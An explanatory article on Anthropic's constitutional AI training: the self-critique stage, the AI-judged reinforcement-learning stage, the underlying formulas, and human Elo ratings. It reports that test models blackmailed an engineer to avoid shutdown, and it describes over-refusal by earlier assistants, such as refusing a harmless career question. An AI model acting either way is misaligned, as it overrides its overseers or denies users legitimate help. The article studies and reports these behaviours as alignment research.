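# Supervised and reinforcement-learning stages of constitutional AI training

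## How assistants were made harmless before constitutional AI, and how they are trained and rated

Constitutional AI is a method developed by Anthropic, an AI company, for training a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers. It replaces tens of thousands of human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles, called the constitution. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and a pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten versions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, an AI judge compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the assistant is trained to give the kind of answer the judge prefers. The second stage is considerably more complicated to run, which raises the question of what it adds to harmlessness, to helpfulness, and to the habit of explaining a refusal instead of just ending the conversation.

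*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) presented the method, partly to fix problems with an assistant that Anthropic had described that April. Yuntao Bai is first author of both papers, so they are easiest to tell apart by month.

### The human-feedback assistant of April 2022

The April assistant was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this with language models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

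Crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, wrote messages to a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to bait the model into using toxic language or helping with harmful acts such as bank robbery, and they picked the *more harmful* reply. Training treated the other reply as the better one. The first batch of data held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches held 74,000 and 2,000, respectively.

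Neither "helpful" nor "harmless" had a tight definition. An earlier Anthropic paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), had described helpfulness as clearly attempting to do the task or answer the question, concisely, as long as this does no harm. The crowdworkers of 2022 had some guidance (not to reward made-up facts, and to expect a polite refusal of anything highly inappropriate), but they mostly applied their own sense of both terms. Their labels were noisy, matching the choices of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%.

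The 2021 paper had already noted that helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict whenever somebody asks for help with a harmful activity. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues measured this conflict by training scoring models on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons alone and testing each on the other kind. The models did significantly worse than chance. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right 50% of the time, so one that scores lower systematically favours the reply that red-teamers marked as harmful.

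The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also showed in the assistants' behaviour. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The April paper attributes this to training that over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores well on a red-teaming prompt, and a model only has to recognise a suspect request to produce it, which is easier than learning to be useful. The human labels had also rewarded evasion. The developers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Model size also helped. Weighting the harmlessness data ten times as heavily reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest scoring model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5%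 in the 52-billion-parameter one.

This work produced two kinds of assistant. The helpful-only model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons, while HH RLHF was trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only model far easier to provoke into harmful responses. The December paper uses retrained versions of both as points of comparison. These versions start from improved pretrained models and skip an earlier step that taught the model to behave as if a long prompt describing a good assistant preceded every conversation. Scores from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

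### Learning by imitation

All of these methods begin with a pretrained language model, which has been trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the pretraining on chosen examples. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood of the target answers:

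$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of prompts with target answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9 and about 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.1, so training focuses on the target tokens the model rates as unlikely.

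The best-known example is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the loss on held-out examples started getting worse, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes, so the researchers made sixteen. The log-likelihood of a reference answer is therefore only a loose proxy for quality.

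Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers. The loss does not depend on whether an answer came from a contractor, a stronger model, or, as in constitutional AI, the model's own revisions. Every answer is treated as correct, flaws included, and the dataset has no way to mark an answer as bad.

### Learning from comparisons

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its own parameters. (Many papers say "reward model".) Nobody supplies those numbers. The data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that won a comparison, and the answer $y_l$ that lost. To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

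$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of one point means a 73% chance of winning and a gap of two means 88%. Training then makes the observed wins as probable as possible:

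$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],\qquad \Delta_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triples, and $\Delta_\phi$ is the winning answer's lead in score.

Comparing two poor answers is still informative if one is better than the other, and ranking answers is often easier than writing them. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by having labellers rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

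A preference model only predicts which answer raters would pick, and it can be badly wrong. In April, Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on a handwritten pair of answers about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a search engine. The models strongly favoured the other, which was long, confident and wrong about the number of electors.

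### Training against the scores, with a penalty for drift

In the reinforcement-learning step the assistant writes answers to a set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm (in these papers PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

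$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's own answers. The second is the drift penalty. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the supervised model the run started from. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the assistant could drift to answers unlike any in the preference model's training data, where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a few stock phrases that happen to score well.

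In practice, the penalty was small. In the April runs the coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the score. Bai and colleagues thought it might be completely unnecessary, and the December paper kept the same settings for its reinforcement learning. The length of the run probably did more than the penalty to limit drift.

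Drift makes a preference model's scores less reliable, as an experiment in the April paper showed. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained assistants against one model and scored them with both. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the assistants' gains were specific to the model they were trained against.

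This step uses a preference model and prompts without answers. The assistant writes the answers itself and learns from its own current behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Direct preference optimisation

Several open attempts to reproduce constitutional AI swap the reinforcement-learning step for something cheaper, direct preference optimisation or DPO. It rests on the fact that the drift-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

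$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ merely rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but DPO gets round this. Solve the equation for the score and the result is $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the assistant itself:

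$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Direct preference optimization uses the preference model's loss with a different score, $s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. This score is how much more likely an answer has become since training began, on a log scale, times $\beta$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Leaving out that weighting can make the model degenerate. The loss has no separate term to limit drift from the reference model because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the reference model inside the loss already limits it.

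DPO learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without building a preference model or sampling during training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "supervised learning-like", and mechanically it is, though supervised fine-tuning doesn't use rejected answers. A weakness of DPO is that its fixed dataset cannot include mistakes the assistant only starts making midway through training. If the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data.

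### Copying an answer and shifting the odds

Imitation trains a model to reproduce a target answer, while preference training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, according to a judgment of which are better. Most of the disagreement about the value of constitutional AI's second stage concerns this difference.

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. Nine times in ten, the model says "I can't answer that". One time in ten, it declines, explains why, and suggests talking to the partner instead. Teaching the second response by imitation requires someone to write or find an example for the dataset, and the model learns the example's content, tone, length and any bad advice in it. With preference training, a judge only has to say which of the two responses is better. If the explained version scores two points higher and $\beta=1$, the formula for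 the best model raises its probability from 10% to 45%. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability rises to 86%.

If the judge instead scores the bare refusal two points higher than the alternative, the refusal's probability at $\beta=1$ rises from 90% to over 98%. The method amplifies bad verdicts as efficiently as good ones. It also works by multiplying the probabilities the model already assigns, so an answer that the model practically never produces stays rare under any moderate score. In a real run, such an answer may never be produced and scored, which is one reason constitutional AI starts with imitation.

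### Elo scores

Anthropic's main yardstick for finished assistants is the Elo score, borrowed from chess. A crowdworker chats with two models at once, each model offers a reply at every turn, and each choice counts as a win for one of them. The researchers throw out comparisons where the worker was unsure, then fit one number per model so that the gaps best account for all the wins. If model A stands $d$ points above model B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

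$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A gap of 100 points gives a win rate of 64%, since $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, since $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.32. Equal scores give 50%. The April paper omits the minus sign from the formula, which works if one subtracts the scores in the other order. This is the same Bradley-Terry curve on another scale, where one preference-model point equals about 174 Elo points.

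Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the finished InstructGPT to their largest imitation-only model in 73.4% of comparisons, plus or minus two points. That converts to a gap of about 176 Elo, which is a fair estimate of how much reinforcement learning can add to imitation on ordinary requests. The result is less clear as a measure of harmlessness, because the labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final ratings, and the prompts came from ordinary customers rather than red-teamers.

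Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Helpfulness and harmlessness get separate scores from separate conversations. The differences also depend on what raters were told to look for. In the December tests, they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only model and HH RLHF was much smaller than in April. Elo scores based on people's choices are more reliable than those computed from a preference model's scores, which in April were well above what crowdworkers' choices supported.

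### Ways of refusing

An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, so a harmlessness score needs to come with a description of how the assistant declines.

An evasive refusal declines a request without engaging with it or explaining the objection. In one sample from *Constitutional AI*, the HH RLHF model was asked how to "get rid of" homeless people and replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". A model that explains its refusal also withholds the harmful help, but it describes what is wrong with the request and often offers an alternative. Asked the same question, the constitutional model objected to treating homeless people as a thing to dispose of, then discussed housing, shelters and addiction treatment.

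Over-refusal differs from evasiveness in that it means declining a harmless request, however the refusal is worded. A curt "no" to someone who wants to make anthrax is evasive, but it isn't an over-refusal because the request is harmful. Declining to discuss kitchen knives is an over-refusal even if the assistant politely explains its reasons at length. When asked which career path is best for a woman, HH RLHF replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this", which is both evasive and an over-refusal.

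## How the supervised stage and the reinforcement-learning stage work

Constitutional AI starts from the helpful-only model, which crowdworkers easily provoked into giving harmful answers. This model is a useful starting point because it follows instructions, including an instruction to criticise its own answer and write a better one.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

Bai and colleagues illustrate the supervised stage with a user's request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers' program then adds a prewritten request for the model to identify ways in which its last response was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program next adds a second prewritten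 request, this time for a rewrite without the harmful content. In its new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble.

The program then throws away everything in between. The training example consists of the user's question followed directly by the revised answer, as if the model had replied that way from the start. A question with a revised answer has the same format as a question with a first answer, so the program can feed it back in for another round. If $\pi_H$ is the helpful-only model, $x$ the prompt and $y_0$ the first answer, round $k$ goes

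$$z_k \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid x,\,y_{k-1},\,c_k), \qquad y_k \sim \pi_H(\cdot \mid x,\,y_{k-1},\,c_k,\,z_k,\,r_k)$$

where $c_k$ is the critique request, $z_k$ the critique, $r_k$ the revision request and $y_k$ the revised answer. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples its text from the distribution on the right. Training keeps only the pairs $(x, y_k)$, so the new model has to produce in one step what the old one reached through a critique and a rewrite.

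The model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the other way round. Bai and colleagues fixed this with few-shot prompting, which means putting several worked examples of the task before the real one. These examples and the principles are part of the human input.

### Sixteen principles, drawn at random

In this stage, a principle is a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision. There are 16 pairs, and the program draws one at random for every round. Most are general and overlap heavily. A few are narrower and cover misogyny, help with crimes such as theft or hacking, or whether the answer would suit young children. One calls for the kind of reply a sensitive friend or therapist might give. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and they think a wider group of people should write future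 versions.

Drawing principles at random can lead to odd revisions. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the first answer gives practical tips. The first revision replaces these with a refusal and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. The second critique identifies no problems, and the third calls for stronger condemnation of theft. The fourth, evidently based on the principle about children, objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for them. The last revision therefore says that stealing is wrong but no longer mentions the law.

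Nearly all the improvement in that sample came from the first revision, but the later revisions are also added to the dataset as targets, whether or not they are improvements. Bai and colleagues admit that the critiques that prompt the revisions are often inaccurate too.

### What the supervised model learns from

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful red-teaming requests, and a pretrained model, shown a few examples, generated another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. The response to each request went through four rounds of critique and revision. To keep the new model useful, Bai and colleagues also took 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts and sampled two answers to each from the helpful-only model, without critique or revision.

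| Training examples | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revised answers to red-team prompts | 182,831 | 4 | 731,324 | 73% |
| Ordinary answers to helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | 2 | 270,592 | 27% |
| All | 318,127 | | 1,001,916 | 100% |

Almost three quarters of the examples show the model how to handle a harmful conversation. This count includes the revisions from all four rounds, following the paper's description of the method. The introduction mentions only the final revisions, and using those alone would have reduced the harmlessness share to about 40%. These shares are based on the number of answers, not tokens, so if the helpful answers were longer than the revised ones, they influenced the loss more than their 27% share suggests.

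Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, not from the helpful-only model that produced the data. It makes one pass through the examples, with 1,024 sequences per update and a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) half that of pretraining. If each example is one sequence, that is about 980 updates. Bai and colleagues call the resulting model SL-CAI.

SL-CAI learns to respond to both ordinary and harmful requests by imitating the helpful-only model, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on human judgments of helpfulness. SL-CAI's training data includes only that model's finished answers.

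### The judge's multiple-choice question

In the reinforcement-learning (RL) stage, SL-CAI first writes two answers to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. The judge model then receives a short text containing the conversation, a principle for choosing between answers, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". In the main version, the judge is a pretrained language model with no assistant training, so it only continues the text. Solved examples of the same task come before this text to show the format.

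These principles are a separate list, also of 16, used for choosing between responses, while the first list gives instructions for editing them. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and another mentions Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi. Three of the 16 are warnings against answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Bai and colleagues added wording of this kind after seeing over-trained models react too harshly to harmful prompts.

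The program picks one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison, so each principle is used in roughly 11,400 comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this "ensembling", although the principles are combined only when one preference model is trained on all the verdicts together. They found that this model behaved noticeably more robustly than one trained on verdicts from a single principle.

To test whether a language model could pick the better of two answers, Bai and colleagues first used 438 pairs for which researchers had already made that choice. Of these, 221 came from the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Models already chose correctly on well over 90% of those, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms. In some of them, the correct choice was a harmless and helpful reply over an evasive one. Accuracy rose with model size. The models tested in 2022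 were not quite as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but the trend suggested that models larger than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with them.

### Soft labels

A crowdworker's choice gives a winner and a loser. The judge gives more than that, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Suppose it puts 30% on "(A)" and 10% on "(B)", with the rest spread over other text. The program rescales the two so that they sum to one, which makes 75% for A and 25% for B. In terms of the log-probabilities $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$,

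$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$$

and the preference model trains on $p$ itself, known as a soft label. A hard label would round it to 1 or 0. With a soft label, the preference-model loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_A)-r_\phi(x,y_B)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which means a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a 75% label, the ideal gap is about 1.1 points. A hard label has no ideal gap because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, even when the judge was close to guessing.

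Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge is fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. They checked its calibration on their own test questions and found it reasonably good.

### Reasoning before the verdict, and why the labels were clamped

In a second version, the judge reasons in writing before it chooses, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The judge in this version is the helpful-only model, since it writes better reasoning than a pretrained model. The question is formatted as a conversation, and the judge's reply opens with "Let's think step-by-step". This reasoning made the larger judges more accurate on the 438 test pairs.

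Chain-of-thought reasoning also made the soft labels overconfident. The reasoning usually states which response is better before the judge model gives its label, so the probability of that option is close to 1 even when the case is finely balanced. Bai and colleagues tried averaging the results of five chains of reasoning on the test pairs, which gave a small further gain but multiplies the computation needed for every label. For training, they instead clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

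The formula for the ideal gap gives 4.6 points for a label of 99%. Clamping the label to 80% reduces the gap to 1.4, and clamping it to 60% reduces the gap to 0.4. Under the best-model formula from the previous section, with $\beta=1$, these three gaps would multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 99, 4 and 1.5, respectively. Real runs don't reach that optimum, so the figures only give a sense of scale. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the finished assistants gave more extreme responses.

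After reasoning, the judge nearly always gives a probability close to 0% or 100%, so nearly every clamped label must be exactly 40% or 60%. The judge may be more accurate in this version, but the preference model learns only which answer the judge chose, not how confident the judge was.

### Preference model and reinforcement learning

The preference model trains on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so 57% of its data comes from the AI. Bai and colleagues could have had the AI judge helpfulness too, but they kept human labels there because they wanted to test whether the method could work without human labels for harm.

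The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF, starting from SL-CAI, and the finished assistant is called RL-CAI. This stage uses all the prompts from the supervised stage, plus 491,142 new red-team prompts and 474,300 new helpfulness prompts written by a model. The totals are 673,973 red-team prompts and 609,596 helpfulness prompts, or about 1.28 million in all, of which people wrote only 14%. New prompts are easy to add at this stage because reinforcement learning doesn't need answers to go with them.

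In this stage, SL-CAI writes the answers that the judge compares, and reinforcement learning then trains that same model. Bai and colleagues suspect that using one model for both gives better results, because the preference model has then trained on the kind of answer it will have to score. As the assistant changes during the run, its answers become less like the ones the preference model trained on. New AI labels on the assistant's latest answers would restore the match, and Bai and colleagues suggest this as a future step, since the whole loop could run without people. In the 2022 experiments, all the harmlessness labels were for SL-CAI's answers.

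### The stages side by side

| | Supervised stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | The helpful-only model's rewritten answers | The judge's choices on harm, people's choices on helpfulness |
| Form of the constitution | 16 pairs of editing requests | 16 criteria for choosing an answer |
| Starting model | Pretrained model | SL-CAI |
| Data | 731,324 revised and 270,592 ordinary answers | 318,127 comparisons, then about 1.28 million prompts |
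| Human labels for harm | None | None |
| Human labels for helpfulness | None directly; the teacher learned from them | 135,296 comparisons |
| RL machinery | None, given a teacher that follows instructions | Preference model, sampling during training and PPO |

Constitutional AI uses no human labels for harm, but people wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the red-team prompts. Human judgments of helpfulness also influence SL-CAI through its teacher, and RL-CAI through the preference model as well.

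The supervised stage is easier to run, but it doesn't obviously require less generated text. Each red-team prompt needs a first answer, four critiques and four revisions, which comes to about 1.65 million pieces of text over the whole set, not counting the helpfulness answers. Labelling for the RL stage needs two answers per prompt, or about 366,000 in total, and in the version without reasoning the judge only has to produce two probabilities. The heavy computation in the RL stage comes afterwards, in the training run, where the assistant has to keep generating answers while its parameters change. That takes specialised software. Bai and colleagues note that the supervised method is more accessible because it doesn't need such software, but they see this partly as a danger because it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

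### Why have both?

Bai and colleagues say the supervised stage is mainly meant to change the distribution of the model's answers "easily and flexibly", which reduces the need for exploration and the length of the RL run. Exploration means trying answers that the model doesn't usually give. If the model nearly always explains how to get into the neighbour's wifi, the judge has few differing answers to compare. After the supervised stage, thoughtful refusals are common enough for the judge to compare them with each other. The RL stage is then meant to make the model better and more reliable.

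Bai and colleagues found that changing the number of editing principles hardly affected the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. They kept all 16 because they expected them to make the model's answers more varied, giving reinforcement learning a wider range of behavior to learn from, but they didn't measure the variety.

This division of labour is plausible, but the 2022 experiments didn't test it. Every RL-CAI run started from SL-CAI, so there is no way to tell how much longer reinforcement learning from AI feedback would have taken without the supervised stage, or whether it would have failed. HH RLHF offers some evidence that it might have worked, since that model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still became much less willing to help with harmful requests. But it learned from human labels, and those labels favoured curt refusals, which a model easily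 produces by chance. Long, considered objections may be harder to produce that way.

The different starting points also make it harder to compare the two assistants. RL-CAI and HH RLHF trained on the same RL prompts, but RL-CAI used AI labels for harm and had gone through a supervised stage, so either could explain any advantage it has over HH RLHF. Comparing RL-CAI with SL-CAI is a better way to judge the second stage, because RL-CAI's training starts from SL-CAI.

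### Where a constitution enters training today

Anthropic has used constitutional AI on its Claude assistants since 2023. An early Anthropic post describes Claude's principles as an updated version of those in the 2022 paper. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a document of about 80 pages. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values they want Claude to have and explain their reasons at length. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because they believe that narrow training can have broad effects. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. The April 2022 assistant, which habitually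 recommended therapy, had accidentally learned something close to this rule.

Anthropic said when it announced the constitution that it uses the document "at various stages of the training process". Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution's contents, conversations to which it is relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The last two appear to derive from the 2022 method, with the responses serving as examples to imitate and the rankings as data for training a preference model. But the announcement doesn't specify which stage uses each kind of data or what each contributes. It refers readers to the system cards, the reports published with each model, for ways Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended.

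*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gives more detail. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix a problem that Anthropic had found in 2025, when models from across the industry sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. For Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time, the great majority of training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had used ordinary chat data for RLHF that included no tool use. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough for chatting but not for acting independently. They describe three kinds of training that draw on the constitution or work alongside it.

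In the first step, which the 2022 recipe did not include, a base model trains on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model trains on this material in the same way as on its pretraining text, not as examples of conversation. In one experiment, a large set of such documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail in test scenarios from 65% to 19%.

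Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and it resembles the earlier critique-and-revision method. In the dataset that worked best for its size, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One copy of Claude drafts a reply. Another reads the exchange and the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrites the reply to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last step, the rate of misaligned behaviour on their tests was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure.

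Their other supervised experiments suggest why the rewriting matters. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the examples with instructions that encouraged the model to consider its values, and deleted those instructions before training, much as the 2022 program deleted its critique requests. The best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. Both datasets showed the right action, but the second more often included the reasoning behind it.

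Reinforcement learning is the third part. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with only general supervised training and three that had also read documents about the constitution. Two of those three also had extra supervised data, one about avoiding harm and the other about the model's own values. All four then had the same kind of RL training for harmlessness. The advantages of the earlier training lasted throughout the RL run, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other. They don't consider documents and imitation a replacement for good RL training, and they list keeping RL rewards consistent with the constitution as a remaining problem.

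Unlike the January announcement, this work reports results by stage, but they don't isolate what reinforcement learning adds, whereas a comparison of SL-CAI with RL-CAI does. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it was quicker to experiment with, and they say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. The models were experimental versions, and the main tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Those tests didn't measure how helpful Claude is at each stage or how it words refusals.

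## What human raters found at each stage

The evidence that the RL stage improves on the supervised stage comes mainly from crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues hired the workers through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. As in April, each worker chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at every turn. They made 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness.

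These choices covered 24 snapshots, each a copy of a model saved at one point in training. Some differ in size, and others come from successive points in the same RL run. The 52-billion-parameter versions of SL-CAI and the finished RL-CAI are two of the 24.

### What the workers compared

Each worker made up their own questions, so no two conversations were alike. Bai and colleagues describe the conversations as similar to, but not the same as, those in the training data. The ratings therefore measure how the models handle the sort of baiting crowdworkers usually try, and an unfamiliar style of attack could produce a different ranking.

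The two models in a comparison also share a conversation. According to the April paper by Bai and colleagues, each earlier reply comes from one of the two models. By the third turn, SL-CAI may be continuing a conversation in which RL-CAI has already declined a request and explained why. Language models tend to imitate the preceding text, so sharing a conversation could make a weaker model look better than it would on its own. Nobody measured how much this affects SL-CAI's results.

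HH RLHF was at a disadvantage because it learned from the labels of an earlier group of workers, while the Surge workers had new instructions to mark down evasive refusals. This makes RL-CAI's lead over HH RLHF harder to interpret but doesn't directly affect the comparison between RL-CAI and SL-CAI, since neither learned from human harm labels.

### How the models ranked

Human raters judged RL-CAI the most harmless of the four assistants, followed by HH RLHF, SL-CAI and the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues call RL-CAI "significantly more harmless" than the other three. They report no significance test, so "significantly" probably just means "by a lot".

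Raters found the helpful-only model more helpful than HH RLHF, and both more helpful than SL-CAI. Bai and colleagues wrote that RL-CAI did very well on harmlessness "without a great cost" to its helpfulness. They also found it less harmful than the human-feedback models at a given level of helpfulness. They don't directly rank RL-CAI against SL-CAI on helpfulness in the text, although their graphs plot both.

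SL-CAI was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model it started from, but that model is a weak baseline because it hasn't learned to act as an assistant. Compared with a better baseline, the helpful-only model that supplied its training examples, SL-CAI was less harmful but also less helpful, even though 27% of those examples were the helpful-only model's ordinary answers to ordinary requests. The supervised stage alone therefore made a tradeoff similar to that of earlier training with human harm labels, and SL-CAI was both less helpful and more harmful than HH RLHF.

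Bai and colleagues also rated the version of RL-CAI whose judge reasoned in writing before choosing. It seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without reasoning. The reasoning version also used a different judge model and clamped labels, so any of the three changes could explain these small differences.

### How large the gaps were

The December paper shows its Elo scores only in graphs. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate values, apparently read from one of those graphs. The win rates below are calculated from the differences between these values using the Elo formula.

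| Model | Harmlessness, read from figure | Helpfulness, read from figure | RL-CAI's win rate on harmlessness | RL-CAI's win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RL-CAI | about 120 | about 110 | | |
| HH RLHF | about 0 | about 100 | 67% | 51% |
| Helpful-only model | about -50 | about 145 | 73% | 45% |

Based on these readings, workers judging harmlessness would prefer RL-CAI's reply to HH RLHF's about two-thirds of the time. On helpfulness, the two models are nearly tied, and the helpful-only model is slightly ahead of both.

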